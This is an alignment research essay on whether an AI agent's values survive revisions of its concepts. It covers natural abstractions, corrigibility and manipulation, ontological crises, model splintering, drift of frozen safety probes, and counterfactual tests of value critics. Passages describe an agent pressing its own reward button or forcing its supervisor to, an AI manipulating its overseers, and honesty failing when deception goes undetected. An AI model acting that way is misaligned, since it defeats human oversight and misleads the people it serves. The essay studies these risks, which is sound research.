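*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. Other work suggests that some of the convergence comes from how researchers measure it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), part of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing space of chance correlations. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) concludes that agreement in overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement about nearest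 neighbors persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the claim about overall geometry. It found that agreement about how items relate to one another survived calibration, extended beyond close neighbors, and generally grew with the models' capacity, but became much weaker under stricter requirements for distances to match.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which examined language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, poses a more serious challenge. On a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1, trained models scored 0.612, while models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. The trained models were similar mainly in the early stages of processing, and they were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture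 and data, not from a common model of reality. The random baseline alone doesn't establish this, since trained networks could be similar for different reasons from untrained ones. But it does show that a high score alone is not evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

Most of these comparisons involve networks that process images or text. The models that matter most for a planning agent are world models that predict the results of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as "largely unexplored" for them. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the networks have learned from the same source. For example, any language model trained on a large body of human writing will have some concept of a ghost, even though ghosts don't exist.

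### Daytime, temperature and ghosts

Byrnes doubted that Wentworth's approach can capture what people care about, because it seemed to start from a three-dimensional world of localized objects. Byrnes thought this was an unpromising way to describe honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell, or even daytime. Wentworth replied that a natural abstraction need not have a location. For example, someone who measures bright light outside their house can be confident that it is also bright outside their office, and "daytime" names the information that all such measurements share.

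The other tests help define daytime. Floodlights make a stadium bright without making it day, so brightness is only a symptom. A definition based on the clock works well near the equator but fails in an Arctic summer. Defining daytime as when the sun is above the horizon works in both cases, and an agent from another planet could easily learn the concept.

Temperature is also a robust concept. Any sizable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent, so temperature is approximately a natural latent. Heating the gas has predictable effects in any laboratory. The concept does have limits. If someone opens a door between a hot room and a cold one, the air has no single temperature for a while. But better understanding doesn't threaten the concept, because an observer who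 could track every molecule could still calculate the temperature, even without needing it.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks how an AI should help someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but no ghosts exist for the AI to make happy. Trees are different, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien could recognize the pattern. Reports of ghosts also resemble each other, but they only give information about the stories people tell. So belief in ghosts, which affects what people do, is a robust concept, but "ghost" is not. Language models would all learn a similar concept of a ghost anyway, so agreement between models is poor evidence of robustness unless they learned from independent sources.

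Honesty and kindness are harder to assess than any of these. Wentworth has suggested that people may not need to precisely define everything they care about if "corrigibility" turns out to be a natural concept.

### Manipulation and free will

An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Disabling its off switch would violate this, but so would talking its supervisor out of wanting to use the switch. Corrigibility therefore depends on a distinction between manipulating people and informing them. So does empowering people, which means helping them achieve their own goals. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people make this distinction with the help of a mistaken picture of free will.

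In Byrnes's account, people treat their surprise at what someone does as an unpredictability built into that person, much as they often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call birthdays exciting. If the unpredictable movements reliably lead to some result, such as a sip of coffee, people say that the person wanted it. They then attribute the wanting to a self that causes things but has no causes itself. This is why people can feel less free when they learn that a hormone from an empty stomach causes their desire for lunch.

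Within this picture, the concepts are simple. People are empowered when they get what they want of their own free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the press traces back to Bob's will instead of theirs, so Bob has manipulated them. A corrigible AI lets events follow from its supervisor's will rather than its own.

People's desires have causes, including biology, circumstances and what others tell them. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AGI to understand these causes in detail. Even a plain fact can change what someone wants, so the better the AGI can predict how each possible remark would change a person's desires, the less sense it can make of the idea that some remarks leave the person's will alone.

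The moon seems to follow people as they walk at night. A NASA engineer can have this impression and still calculate lunar trajectories correctly by setting it aside and using a better model. Byrnes worries that an AGI would likewise set aside its intuitive picture of people. If it planned with an accurate model of human psychology that did not include the concept of manipulation, its aversion to manipulation would not restrain it.

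Byrnes looked for a better definition of manipulation and did not find one. One proposal is to recognize agents as things whose results we can predict better than the steps they take. That doesn't help, because a person whom an AI had brainwashed into making paperclips would still count as an agent if they used ingenious methods. Another proposal is to build an AI that doesn't try to influence what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands it, and that beliefs and desires are hard to separate. Byrnes currently guesses that these concepts have no precise definition that would be useful for alignment.

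Wentworth replies that general intelligence seems to work by dividing problems into subproblems. If the part of a mind working on one subproblem could take over the other parts, the mind would get little done. Any capable AGI must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other, which suggests that non-manipulation is a natural concept. Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't define this concept. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. When people concentrate on one step of a plan, the rest of the plan stays at the back of their minds, much as the rest of a painting affects how they see one corner of it. Wentworth answers that people often do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

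Others tried to define manipulation without relying on the idea of free will. One commenter described deception as saying false or misleading things that predictably give someone false beliefs, so that they act in the deceiver's interest. Alignment researcher Max Harms distinguished changing people's plans from changing their values. An AI may change someone's plans by telling them that a store is closed, but it should not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes softened one criticism in response, but he has no good idea how to give a brain-like AGI such an abstract motivation. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, suggested asking whether people regard a change in their own opinions as legitimate. For example, many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it. Demski expects that what makes a change legitimate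 is as complex as human values. Others think letting people judge each case would work well enough in practice, but Byrnes worries that an AGI could gradually shift people's standards.

Of these proposals, the definition of deception looks the most robust. What the speaker knew, what the speaker said and what was true can all leave evidence, and that evidence is usually consistent. When an AI changes what someone ultimately wants, the evidence conflicts. The person may have objected beforehand and approve afterward, and as Byrnes notes, victims of brainwashing are by definition happy with the result. "Manipulation" may therefore combine a fairly robust concept, deception, with a fragile one. Temperature, too, is most useful to observers with limited knowledge, but a perfectly informed observer could still calculate the temperature of a gas, whereas nobody has yet said what such an observer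 should calculate to tell good counsel from manipulation.

### Robust is not the same as intended

A concept can pass every test of robustness and still be the wrong one for an agent to value. Suppose an agent receives reward whenever its supervisor presses a button. Camera footage, the voltage in the wire and the supervisor's memory all provide evidence of the press. The press causes the reward wherever and whenever it happens, and any competent world model would include this fact. If the agent came to value the button being pressed, that value could survive almost any improvement in the agent's understanding. The agent would also have a reason to press the button itself, or to force the supervisor to.

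| | What the programmers intended | Not what they intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | Room temperature, for an agent that runs a heating system | The pressing of the reward button |
| **Fragile** | Not manipulating people, if Byrnes is right | The luck in a pair of lucky underwear |

Better understanding may help with the underwear, because an agent that learns the underwear doesn't bring luck has one less thing for the value to attach to. It won't help with the button, because the agent isn't mistaken about it. So an agent that valued only robust concepts would not necessarily be safe.

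Programmers also cannot solve the problem by choosing only robust concepts as targets, because some of the concepts people care about may be fragile. Byrnes asks why anyone should want an AI to avoid manipulation if the concept of manipulation is confused, but does not conclude that people should stop wanting AIs to avoid it.

People can understand a concept clearly without knowing how much to value it. Wentworth expects some of an AI's concepts to be new to people but understandable once seen, as snow is to someone from a desert. Byrnes's counterexample is a human mind running on a computer. Someone who first hears of this may understand the concept at once, but they still have to work out whether they care about such minds, by drawing analogies, perhaps reading some philosophy, and noticing their own reactions. Wentworth thinks an AI could model this process well enough to predict where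 people would end up. To Byrnes, that sounds like building a second AI with human-like drives inside the first. The outer AI would be unnecessary if the inner one could be trusted, and might not notice if it couldn't.

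## What happens to a value when its concept is revised?

People prized jade for thousands of years as one kind of stone. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that it was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Did people who had valued jade now value both minerals?

Jade is an example of a concept that splits. An agent can also merge two concepts or drop one. A concept can also keep its meaning while the network changes its encoding. Each of these revisions affects a value function differently.

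### Splitting, merging and dropping

Suppose a critic gives jade a weight of 10, and the agent then learns to tell the two minerals apart. If the old jade variable stays in the world model as a category that covers both, the value stays where it was. If two new variables replace it, they could inherit its weight in several ways:

| Inheritance | Jadeite | Nephrite | Choice between jadeite and something worth 6 |
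|---|---|---|---|
| Both inherit in full | 10 | 10 | Jadeite |
| Nephrite takes everything | 0 | 10 | The other thing |
| They share equally | 5 | 5 | The other thing |
| Neither inherits | 0 | 0 | The other thing |

If all the jade in training was nephrite, the first two rows fit the rewards equally well. If the training jade included both minerals and both earned 10, only the first row fits, but the agent needs its old records or new rewards to find this out. The last row is also possible. Byrnes has suggested that an AGI might abandon a confused concept, build new ones that start neutral, and end up indifferent to something it used to value.

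Merging two concepts creates the opposite problem. Ancient astronomers thought the morning star and the evening star were two objects, but both are Venus. Suppose an agent gave the morning star a weight of 10 and the evening star a weight of −4. If both old features now become active whenever Venus is visible, Venus is worth 6. If one new variable replaces them and takes the average of their weights, Venus is worth 3.

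Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a sealed jar went out once the air could hold no more of it. An agent that shared this belief might put a weight of −10 on air full of phlogiston. Once it learns about oxygen, its phlogiston variable stays at zero, so the weight has no effect and the aversion disappears. If the agent disliked such air only because animals suffocate in it, it can go on avoiding the same jars because their air lacks oxygen. But an agent that disliked phlogiston for its own sake has no obvious replacement for the concept.

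### When only the encoding changes

In a neural network, a concept is often a pattern of activity across many units, which we can picture as an arrow. A linear readout, the simplest kind of critic, takes a weighted sum of the units' activity. Its weights form an arrow too. If both arrows have length 1, the value depends only on the angle θ between them:

V = cos θ

Suppose the critic's weights line up exactly with the coin pattern. The angle between them is 0, so V = cos 0° = 1. If further training rotates the coin pattern by 60 degrees while the weights stay fixed, V falls to cos 60° = 0.5. The agent now values coins half as much, even though it recognizes them as well as before and its beliefs about them haven't changed.

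If every value halved, the agent's choices would stay the same. But if the agent values something else at 0.7 and that pattern has not moved, it will now give up a coin, worth 0.5, to get it. Other concepts can also gain value by accident. If the wall pattern starts at right angles to the coin pattern, walls are worth 0 at first. If both patterns then turn by 60 degrees, with the wall pattern moving toward the coin pattern's old position, the wall pattern ends up 30 degrees from the weights and walls are worth cos 30° = 0.87. The agent now prefers walls to coins, although it never confused the two.

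A critic that is still learning would correct its estimate of 0.5 for a coin that gives a reward of 1, because the delta rule moves the estimate toward the reward received. If the critic were frozen, the estimate would stay at 0.5.

### Do fixed readouts survive further training?

The closest measurements come from probes, small models that researchers train to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as the critic above. Researchers can freeze a probe, train the network further, and test whether the probe still detects the concept. They usually score it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

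In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for four concepts, including harmful requests and personal information, on two language models. Storing the model's weights less precisely lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) did so in 43–54%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still had the concepts but encoded them differently.

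*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to distinguish safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", from unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then applied the probes to successors that developers had trained further, either as chat assistants or on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

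The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because fragility varied greatly among the concepts Duan tested. Probes for personal information suffered large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes trained on the same set of requests that Tsatsos used. The difference in concepts can't be the whole explanation, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes for these requests lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC when a smaller model was fine-tuned on refusals.

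AUC also understates the effect on a value. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, but their size matters when an agent weighs one concept against another. In the successors trained on written reasoning, Tsatsos's probes kept 88–98% of the available gap between safe and unsafe requests, while the cosine rule alone predicted 82–86%. A value that shrank in proportion would lose 2–12% of its weight, enough to reverse some close decisions.

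Longer training can do much more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained intact. Rotating, stretching and shifting the old patterns restored the probes completely, while rotation alone recovered only about half the loss. So the example with a single angle is simpler than what happens in real networks.

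Results for reinforcement learning are mixed. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that further training by reinforcement learning hardly changed models internally. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward. When the probe was refitted at each stage, its score still fell to 0.792, so almost half the loss remained.

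The way a model uses a concept can also change while the concept stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how language models represent who wrote a text. Probes on the text itself carried over from base models to their successors with little loss, and the main change was in how the models used this information later on. By analogy, an agent's values could change even if its concepts kept their meaning and encoding. The direct test would be to freeze the critic of a reinforcement-learning agent, which none of these experiments did.

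### Drift in brains

Brains also change how they encode what an animal already knows. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how neurons represent a task without a change in performance, which distinguishes it from learning and forgetting.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analyzed recordings from mice that ran a virtual maze for several weeks. The mice performed steadily throughout, but 60% of the neurons that had responded strongly to particular locations changed which locations they responded to within two weeks. A linear readout fitted on one day was less accurate on days further from it. Changing the readout's weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to keep up with the neural changes. The team showed that the delta rule could make these adjustments,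 though it needs the mouse's true position to calculate the error.

A readout may be able to follow drift without being given the correct answers. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) reports simulations in which a readout adapted using only changes in which neurons were active together. It worked better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because slight changes look like noise. The recorded mouse neurons do sometimes change this abruptly, but nobody knows whether the brain uses these changes in this way. Duan found something similar in language models, where matching old activity to new activity without labels repaired all 111 degraded probes that needed it. This approach might let a value follow a concept whose encoding has changed. It would not help with jade, because matching patterns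 can't determine whether jadeite should be as valuable as nephrite.

Drift may affect the brain's own readouts less than these studies suggest. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the measured drift to changes in how animals sample what is in front of them. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that neurons may become more or less excitable in a way that disrupts an experimenter's decoder but not the brain's own readout. *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* found that neurons encoding how much reward a cue predicts kept doing so over several days. This result is the most relevant to values, though a few days with the same cues is not a demanding test.

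### Translating a value into a new model

When an agent replaces its whole world model, it needs to work out which parts of the new model correspond to which parts of the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for doing this with simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and gives the probability of moving between them after each action and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function that assigns a number to every state of the old model.

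The procedure looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction and requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The models should also make similar predictions about what the agent will see. A computer program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

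De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle square almost evenly between two old ones. The last column below applies the same map to a different goal:

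| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But the models are far from a perfect match. If the agent moves right from the new middle square, it reaches square 4. Predicting this move through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and square 5 a probability of 50%, because a four-square corridor can't fully represent a five-square one.

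The formula also determines what happens to values in the other revisions. If jadeite and nephrite both behave as the old model predicted jade would, both correspond to jade and inherit its full value. A state that merges several old ones gets an average of their values. If no new state corresponds to air full of phlogiston, the old aversion to it has no effect. These results depend on which states behave alike, so they could differ from what the programmers or the agent would choose after thinking about it.

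De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The search can settle on a map that is better than similar maps but not the best overall, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions never change. Finally, it requires an old model with the goal explicitly written into it, whereas a trained critic's goals are implicit in its weights.

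### Values in someone else's model

An AI that is supposed to help people has to translate their values out of their world models, and it cannot see those models directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes this problem and models a person as choosing actions to maximize E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u. The inputs X are mostly latent variables, such as whether someone else is happy. For example, a person may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

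Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. They may miss a genocide that the pictures don't make obvious, and give a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's.

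An AI that plans with the person's model inherits that model's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, better model, the variables the person cares about may not exist there. Wentworth wants a way to tell whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world, and if so, to what. Both questions are easier to answer for robust concepts, but the pointers problem also covers fragile ones.

### Model splintering

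The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where moving to a new model leaves old concepts, or goals that depend on them, poorly defined. One of his examples, adapted from Yudkowsky, is a task of sorting "rubes" (smooth red cubes) from "bleggs" (furry blue eggs), with a reward of 1 for each red object.

An agent that also notices shape and texture could learn to count red objects, cubes or smooth objects. All three rules give the same total as long as every object is an ordinary rube (a smooth red cube) or blegg (a furry blue egg). If a furry red egg appears, only the first rule counts it, so the reward has splintered. Learning about more features does no harm until features that used to occur together no longer do.

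A reward splinters if the new model has no natural version of it, or has several that disagree by more than some tolerance. The versions must be natural because a rule like "count red objects, except this one" also agrees with all past rewards. Without this restriction, every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong asks that natural versions have simple definitions but leaves the measure of simplicity open.

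Several small revisions can also hide a split that one large revision would reveal. Suppose an agent first considers only color and extends the rule "count red objects" to the wider world. When it later notices shape, that rule seems to carry over unchanged, even though the original training also fits "count cubes". Armstrong therefore recommends comparing a new model with the original training situations, not the latest version of the goal.

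When a reward splinters, the agent could ask people which version they meant. This works if people have a preference that they failed to express. It doesn't work if the revision has also splintered their concept, as might have happened to someone asked in 1863 whether jadeite was as good as nephrite.

### Keep updating, or stop?

Asking people means continuing to learn values from their answers, which has risks of its own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes presents the choice as a dilemma. Spelled out, the argument is as follows:

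1. An AGI learns its values from labels that some system supplies, such as "good" and "bad" or "honest" and "dishonest".
2. The labels match what the programmers intended in familiar situations, but not in every possible one.
3. A capable AGI will eventually face unfamiliar situations, for example because of new technology.
4. If it keeps updating its values, it will learn to value whatever earns good labels there, including things the programmers never wanted.
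5. The AGI also has to keep learning about the world, and this changes its concepts.
6. If it stops updating its values, they will depend on concepts that no longer mean what they did when the labels shaped them.

The fourth step is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One example is a lie that goes unpunished because nobody detects it. The sixth step covers all the revisions above. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about particular values. If nobody locks in the belief that torture is bad, we can't easily predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking it in prevents moral growth and may make the result brittle.

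Freezing the concepts too might avoid the problem, but it could make new tasks harder to learn. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on one task after another and found that anchoring an old representation reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. Replaying examples from earlier tasks preserved the old skills while the representations kept drifting. An AGI could similarly rehearse old, trusted labels as its concepts change, but those labels would not cover the new cases where the old and revised concepts differ.

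Byrnes finds both branches of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable and describes going back and forth between them. Byrnes's current answer is mostly to keep updating, as people do. Byrnes also hopes to postpone some of the unfamiliar situations by first building an AGI that works out what to do about more dangerous AI and advises people. The delay would be limited, because philosophical thinking can severely change an ontology even without new technology. Byrnes expects an AGI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it, as someone might avoid cigarettes so as not to start wanting them.

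The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. People who keep updating their values live among others of similar power, who can catch and shame them. Byrnes worries in the same essay that honesty might collapse in an AGI with no realistic chance of getting caught. Foresight protects whatever an AGI values at the time, so it helps only if those values are already good.

Byrnes also corrects an earlier view that pausing some updates partly explains why people stay kind when kindness doesn't benefit them. Byrnes now thinks that pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias, and that what matters is whether the reward function responds to the right thing, such as the belief that somebody else is happy.

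### Could most values survive?

Some people expect conceptual revisions to do much less harm. One argument is that people ultimately value certain feelings, such as feeling loved or safe. The brain computes these feelings from patterns in experience, such as a smile, and learning that smiling faces are made of atoms doesn't change the computation. This fits Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which hardwired circuits produce innate reactions without using learned concepts directly.

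But a value that survives in this way may no longer concern the outside world. De Blanc considered a similar solution for artificial agents, defining their goals entirely in terms of sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but rejected it because these inputs are only a proxy for what the builders care about and the agent may try to manipulate them. The solution also doesn't fit the person with the missing friend, who wants the friend to be happy, not just to feel sure of it.

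Another argument is that agents can usually translate their values. If an agent wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, learning what the gear does in the whole machine gives it no reason to want something else. Learning how a friend's cells work rarely changes how much someone likes that friend. If the old concept was accurate at its own level of description, learning about other levels doesn't change it.

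Critics reply that even the gear is not a simple case, because as the gear wears down and someone replaces its parts, the agent has to decide what counts as the same gear. The agent may also discover that it cared about whichever gear drives the piston, so a replacement would do just as well. Defenders would say the agent is learning about a value it had all along, but an observer may be unable to distinguish this from a change in the value.

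A revision probably causes more trouble the more of the ontology it changes. Byrnes quotes Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing faith in God is at most a mild crisis of this kind. A world of people and matter is much like the old one with the number of gods set to zero, whereas a world of microscopic particles is far less familiar. But even a mild change can matter greatly if many values depend on the missing part. Suppose someone has justified almost every duty as a way to make dead ancestors happy, and then stops believing that the ancestors still exist. Their new world model is compatible with abandoning those duties, keeping them for other reasons, or reinterpreting "making the ancestors happy" as honoring their memory.

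## What can be learned by changing the situation and watching the value estimate?

A trained critic can't explain which features its value estimates depend on, but it produces an estimate for any situation researchers feed into it. They can change one feature of a situation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the estimate changes. Such a change is called a counterfactual edit, and making one requires no knowledge of how the network works inside.

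In CoinRun, a researcher could take a screen that shows the coin beside the wall and erase the coin. If the estimate stays the same, value has no attachment to the coin in that situation. If it drops, the result is less precise, because erasing the coin switches off every concept that responds to it, perhaps including "yellow thing" and "round thing". (Editing the network's internal activity can be more selective.)

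### Ranking edited situations

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, turn this idea into a routine test:

1. Collect situations that have some property, such as those in which the agent is facing a diamond.
2. Make several edited versions of each one.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide how a well-informed critic should rank the versions. This is the expected ordering.
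4. Run the critic on every version, with its weights frozen.
5. Count a success if the estimates satisfy every inequality in the expected ordering.
6. Divide the number of successes by the number of situations.

The game is Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a sword, and the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each one in an episode. It also receives −0.1 for each point of health it loses and +0.1 for each point it regains. The agent needs food, water and energy to stay healthy.

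The team trained a standard actor-critic agent and tested its critic after 10 billion steps. At that point, the agent collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 new episodes. The agent receives a symbolic description, rather than an image, of what occupies each nearby square and what it is carrying, so the team could change one entry without altering the others.

Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe. For each successful episode, the team took the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. It left out 21 cases in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. The test for iron, which takes a stone pickaxe, worked in the same way. The last column below gives the success rate for a critic that ranks the versions at random:

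| Expected ordering | Situations | Success rate | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe ranks above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe ranks above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant ranks above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Visible water adds value, and adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
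| Visible cows add value, and add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectible, but the success rate alone doesn't establish this. A critic that adds 1 for a diamond and 1 for a pickaxe, and represents no connection between them, would also pass every time. It would give 2 to the situation with both, 1 to those with only one, and 0 to the situation with neither. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. However, the same paper reports that tools usually lower the actual critic's estimates, which is evidence against this simple explanation. If a pickaxe subtracted 0.2 instead of adding 1, the simple critic would give 0.8 to the situation with both and 1 to the diamond alone, so it would fail.

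### Tools as bad news

The critic's estimates start high in each episode and fall almost to zero as the agent collects achievements. The agent has no memory, so the team suspected that the critic was using the inventory to track progress. They tested this by swapping the inventories between an observation 20% of the way through each episode and one 80% of the way through. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, both observations got a lower estimate with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

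This is a crude but sensible measure of progress, since each achievement is rewarded only once. It can also hide other things the critic has learned. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet the critic typically values a situation with stone and a wood pickaxe less than one with stone and no pickaxe. The pickaxe lowers the estimate because it is a sign that the agent has already collected some of the available rewards, though someone who saw only this result might conclude that the agent dislikes pickaxes.

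When few rewards are left, staying alive has a slightly negative expected return. Losing a point of health gives a reward of −0.1, and regaining it gives 0.1, but the later reward is discounted. With a discount rate of 0.99 and ten steps in between, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01. Walking into lava ends the episode with no negative reward, and 69% of episodes ended this way. The share was 78% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64% when it hadn't. Just before the agent entered the lava, the value estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was at two or below in 99%. The discounted rewards are enough to explain this behavior, which the paper compares to depression in people.

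When the team trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behavior disappeared, and the agent got much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This supports the explanation, but a penalty also trains an agent to be careful near lava, so the result doesn't show how many of the earlier deaths were accidents.

All these results come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different way of tracking progress. The replacements were also not neutral, because the agent can mine the stone that replaced diamonds and iron, and an unripe plant may ripen later. The tests used moments just before a success, so they show little about diamonds that are still far away. If the agent saw camera images instead of symbols, even removing an object cleanly would be difficult.

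Like AUC, a success rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. For the plants, though, the paper reports an average difference of 0.65, compared with a reward of 1 for eating a plant. The experimenters choose the orderings, so the method can only test ideas that someone has already had. Naderi and colleagues thought of testing the inventory because a plot of the estimates over an episode looked strange.

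### Earlier tests of learned reward functions

When nobody can write down a suitable reward function, engineers can train a network to predict reward from examples or human judgments. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tested such networks with hand-made edits. Michaud, Gleave and Russell, who wrote the paper, knew of no earlier work that applied neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

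In one of their environments, a goal block appears in one of two corners of a small grid, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering it. The learned reward function received pictures from before and after each move. A sensitivity map, which shows how much each pixel affects the output, suggested that the function relied almost entirely on the later picture. This was surprising because a successful agent hides the goal in that picture. The team guessed that the function had learned to output 1 unless a goal was visible, and editing the pictures confirmed this. The output was close to 1 with the goal removed, close to 0 with two goals and the agent on one of them, and negative with many goals.

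Yet an agent trained on this faulty function in a world with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal earned about 0 and everything else earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. In a world with an object that destroys all the goals, the flaw would be disastrous because the agent would go straight to that object.

The same thing happened in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward function relied mainly on the score display. Its output became much noisier when the team removed the display, but an agent trained on the noisy output still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. A large change in output may thus have little effect on behavior. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, but a tiny change can if it swaps the best and second-best outcomes. Likewise, how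 far an edit moves a critic's estimate may not show how much the edit will change behavior.

### Dividing the estimate among features

Erasing one feature at a time can miss an attachment. If a critic outputs 10 whenever a coin or a wall is present, erasing either one has no effect, because the other is still there. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a feature's contribution over every possible set of other features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply them to value estimates, among other things. With n features, the share of feature i is

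φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ], summed over all sets C of features that leave out i

Here |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the value estimate when only those features are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in C come before i when someone reveals all the features in random order. For a coin and a wall, the formula becomes

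φ_coin = ½ [ v(coin) − v(nothing) ] + ½ [ v(coin, wall) − v(wall) ]

The shares always add up to the difference between the full estimate and the estimate with nothing known.

A critic has no output for a partly known situation, so the unknown features have to be filled in somehow. The conditional method averages over situations that match the known features. The marginal method draws the unknown features from all situations, whether or not they fit the known ones. Suppose a critic outputs 10 if there is a wall and 0 otherwise, and ignores coins. In half of the training situations there are both a coin and a wall, and in the rest there is neither. For a situation with both, the two methods disagree:

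| Method | v(nothing) | v(coin) | v(wall) | v(coin, wall) | Coin's share | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Marginal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional method, which measures how informative each feature is about the value. This method gives the wrong answer when used to find attachments here, because it assigns half the credit to a coin that doesn't affect the critic's output. The marginal method correctly assigns the coin no credit, but it requires running the critic on coins without walls, which never appeared in training. Beechey and colleagues object that such combinations may not correspond to any valid state, in which case the critic's output can't be interpreted.

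### Edits that create impossible situations

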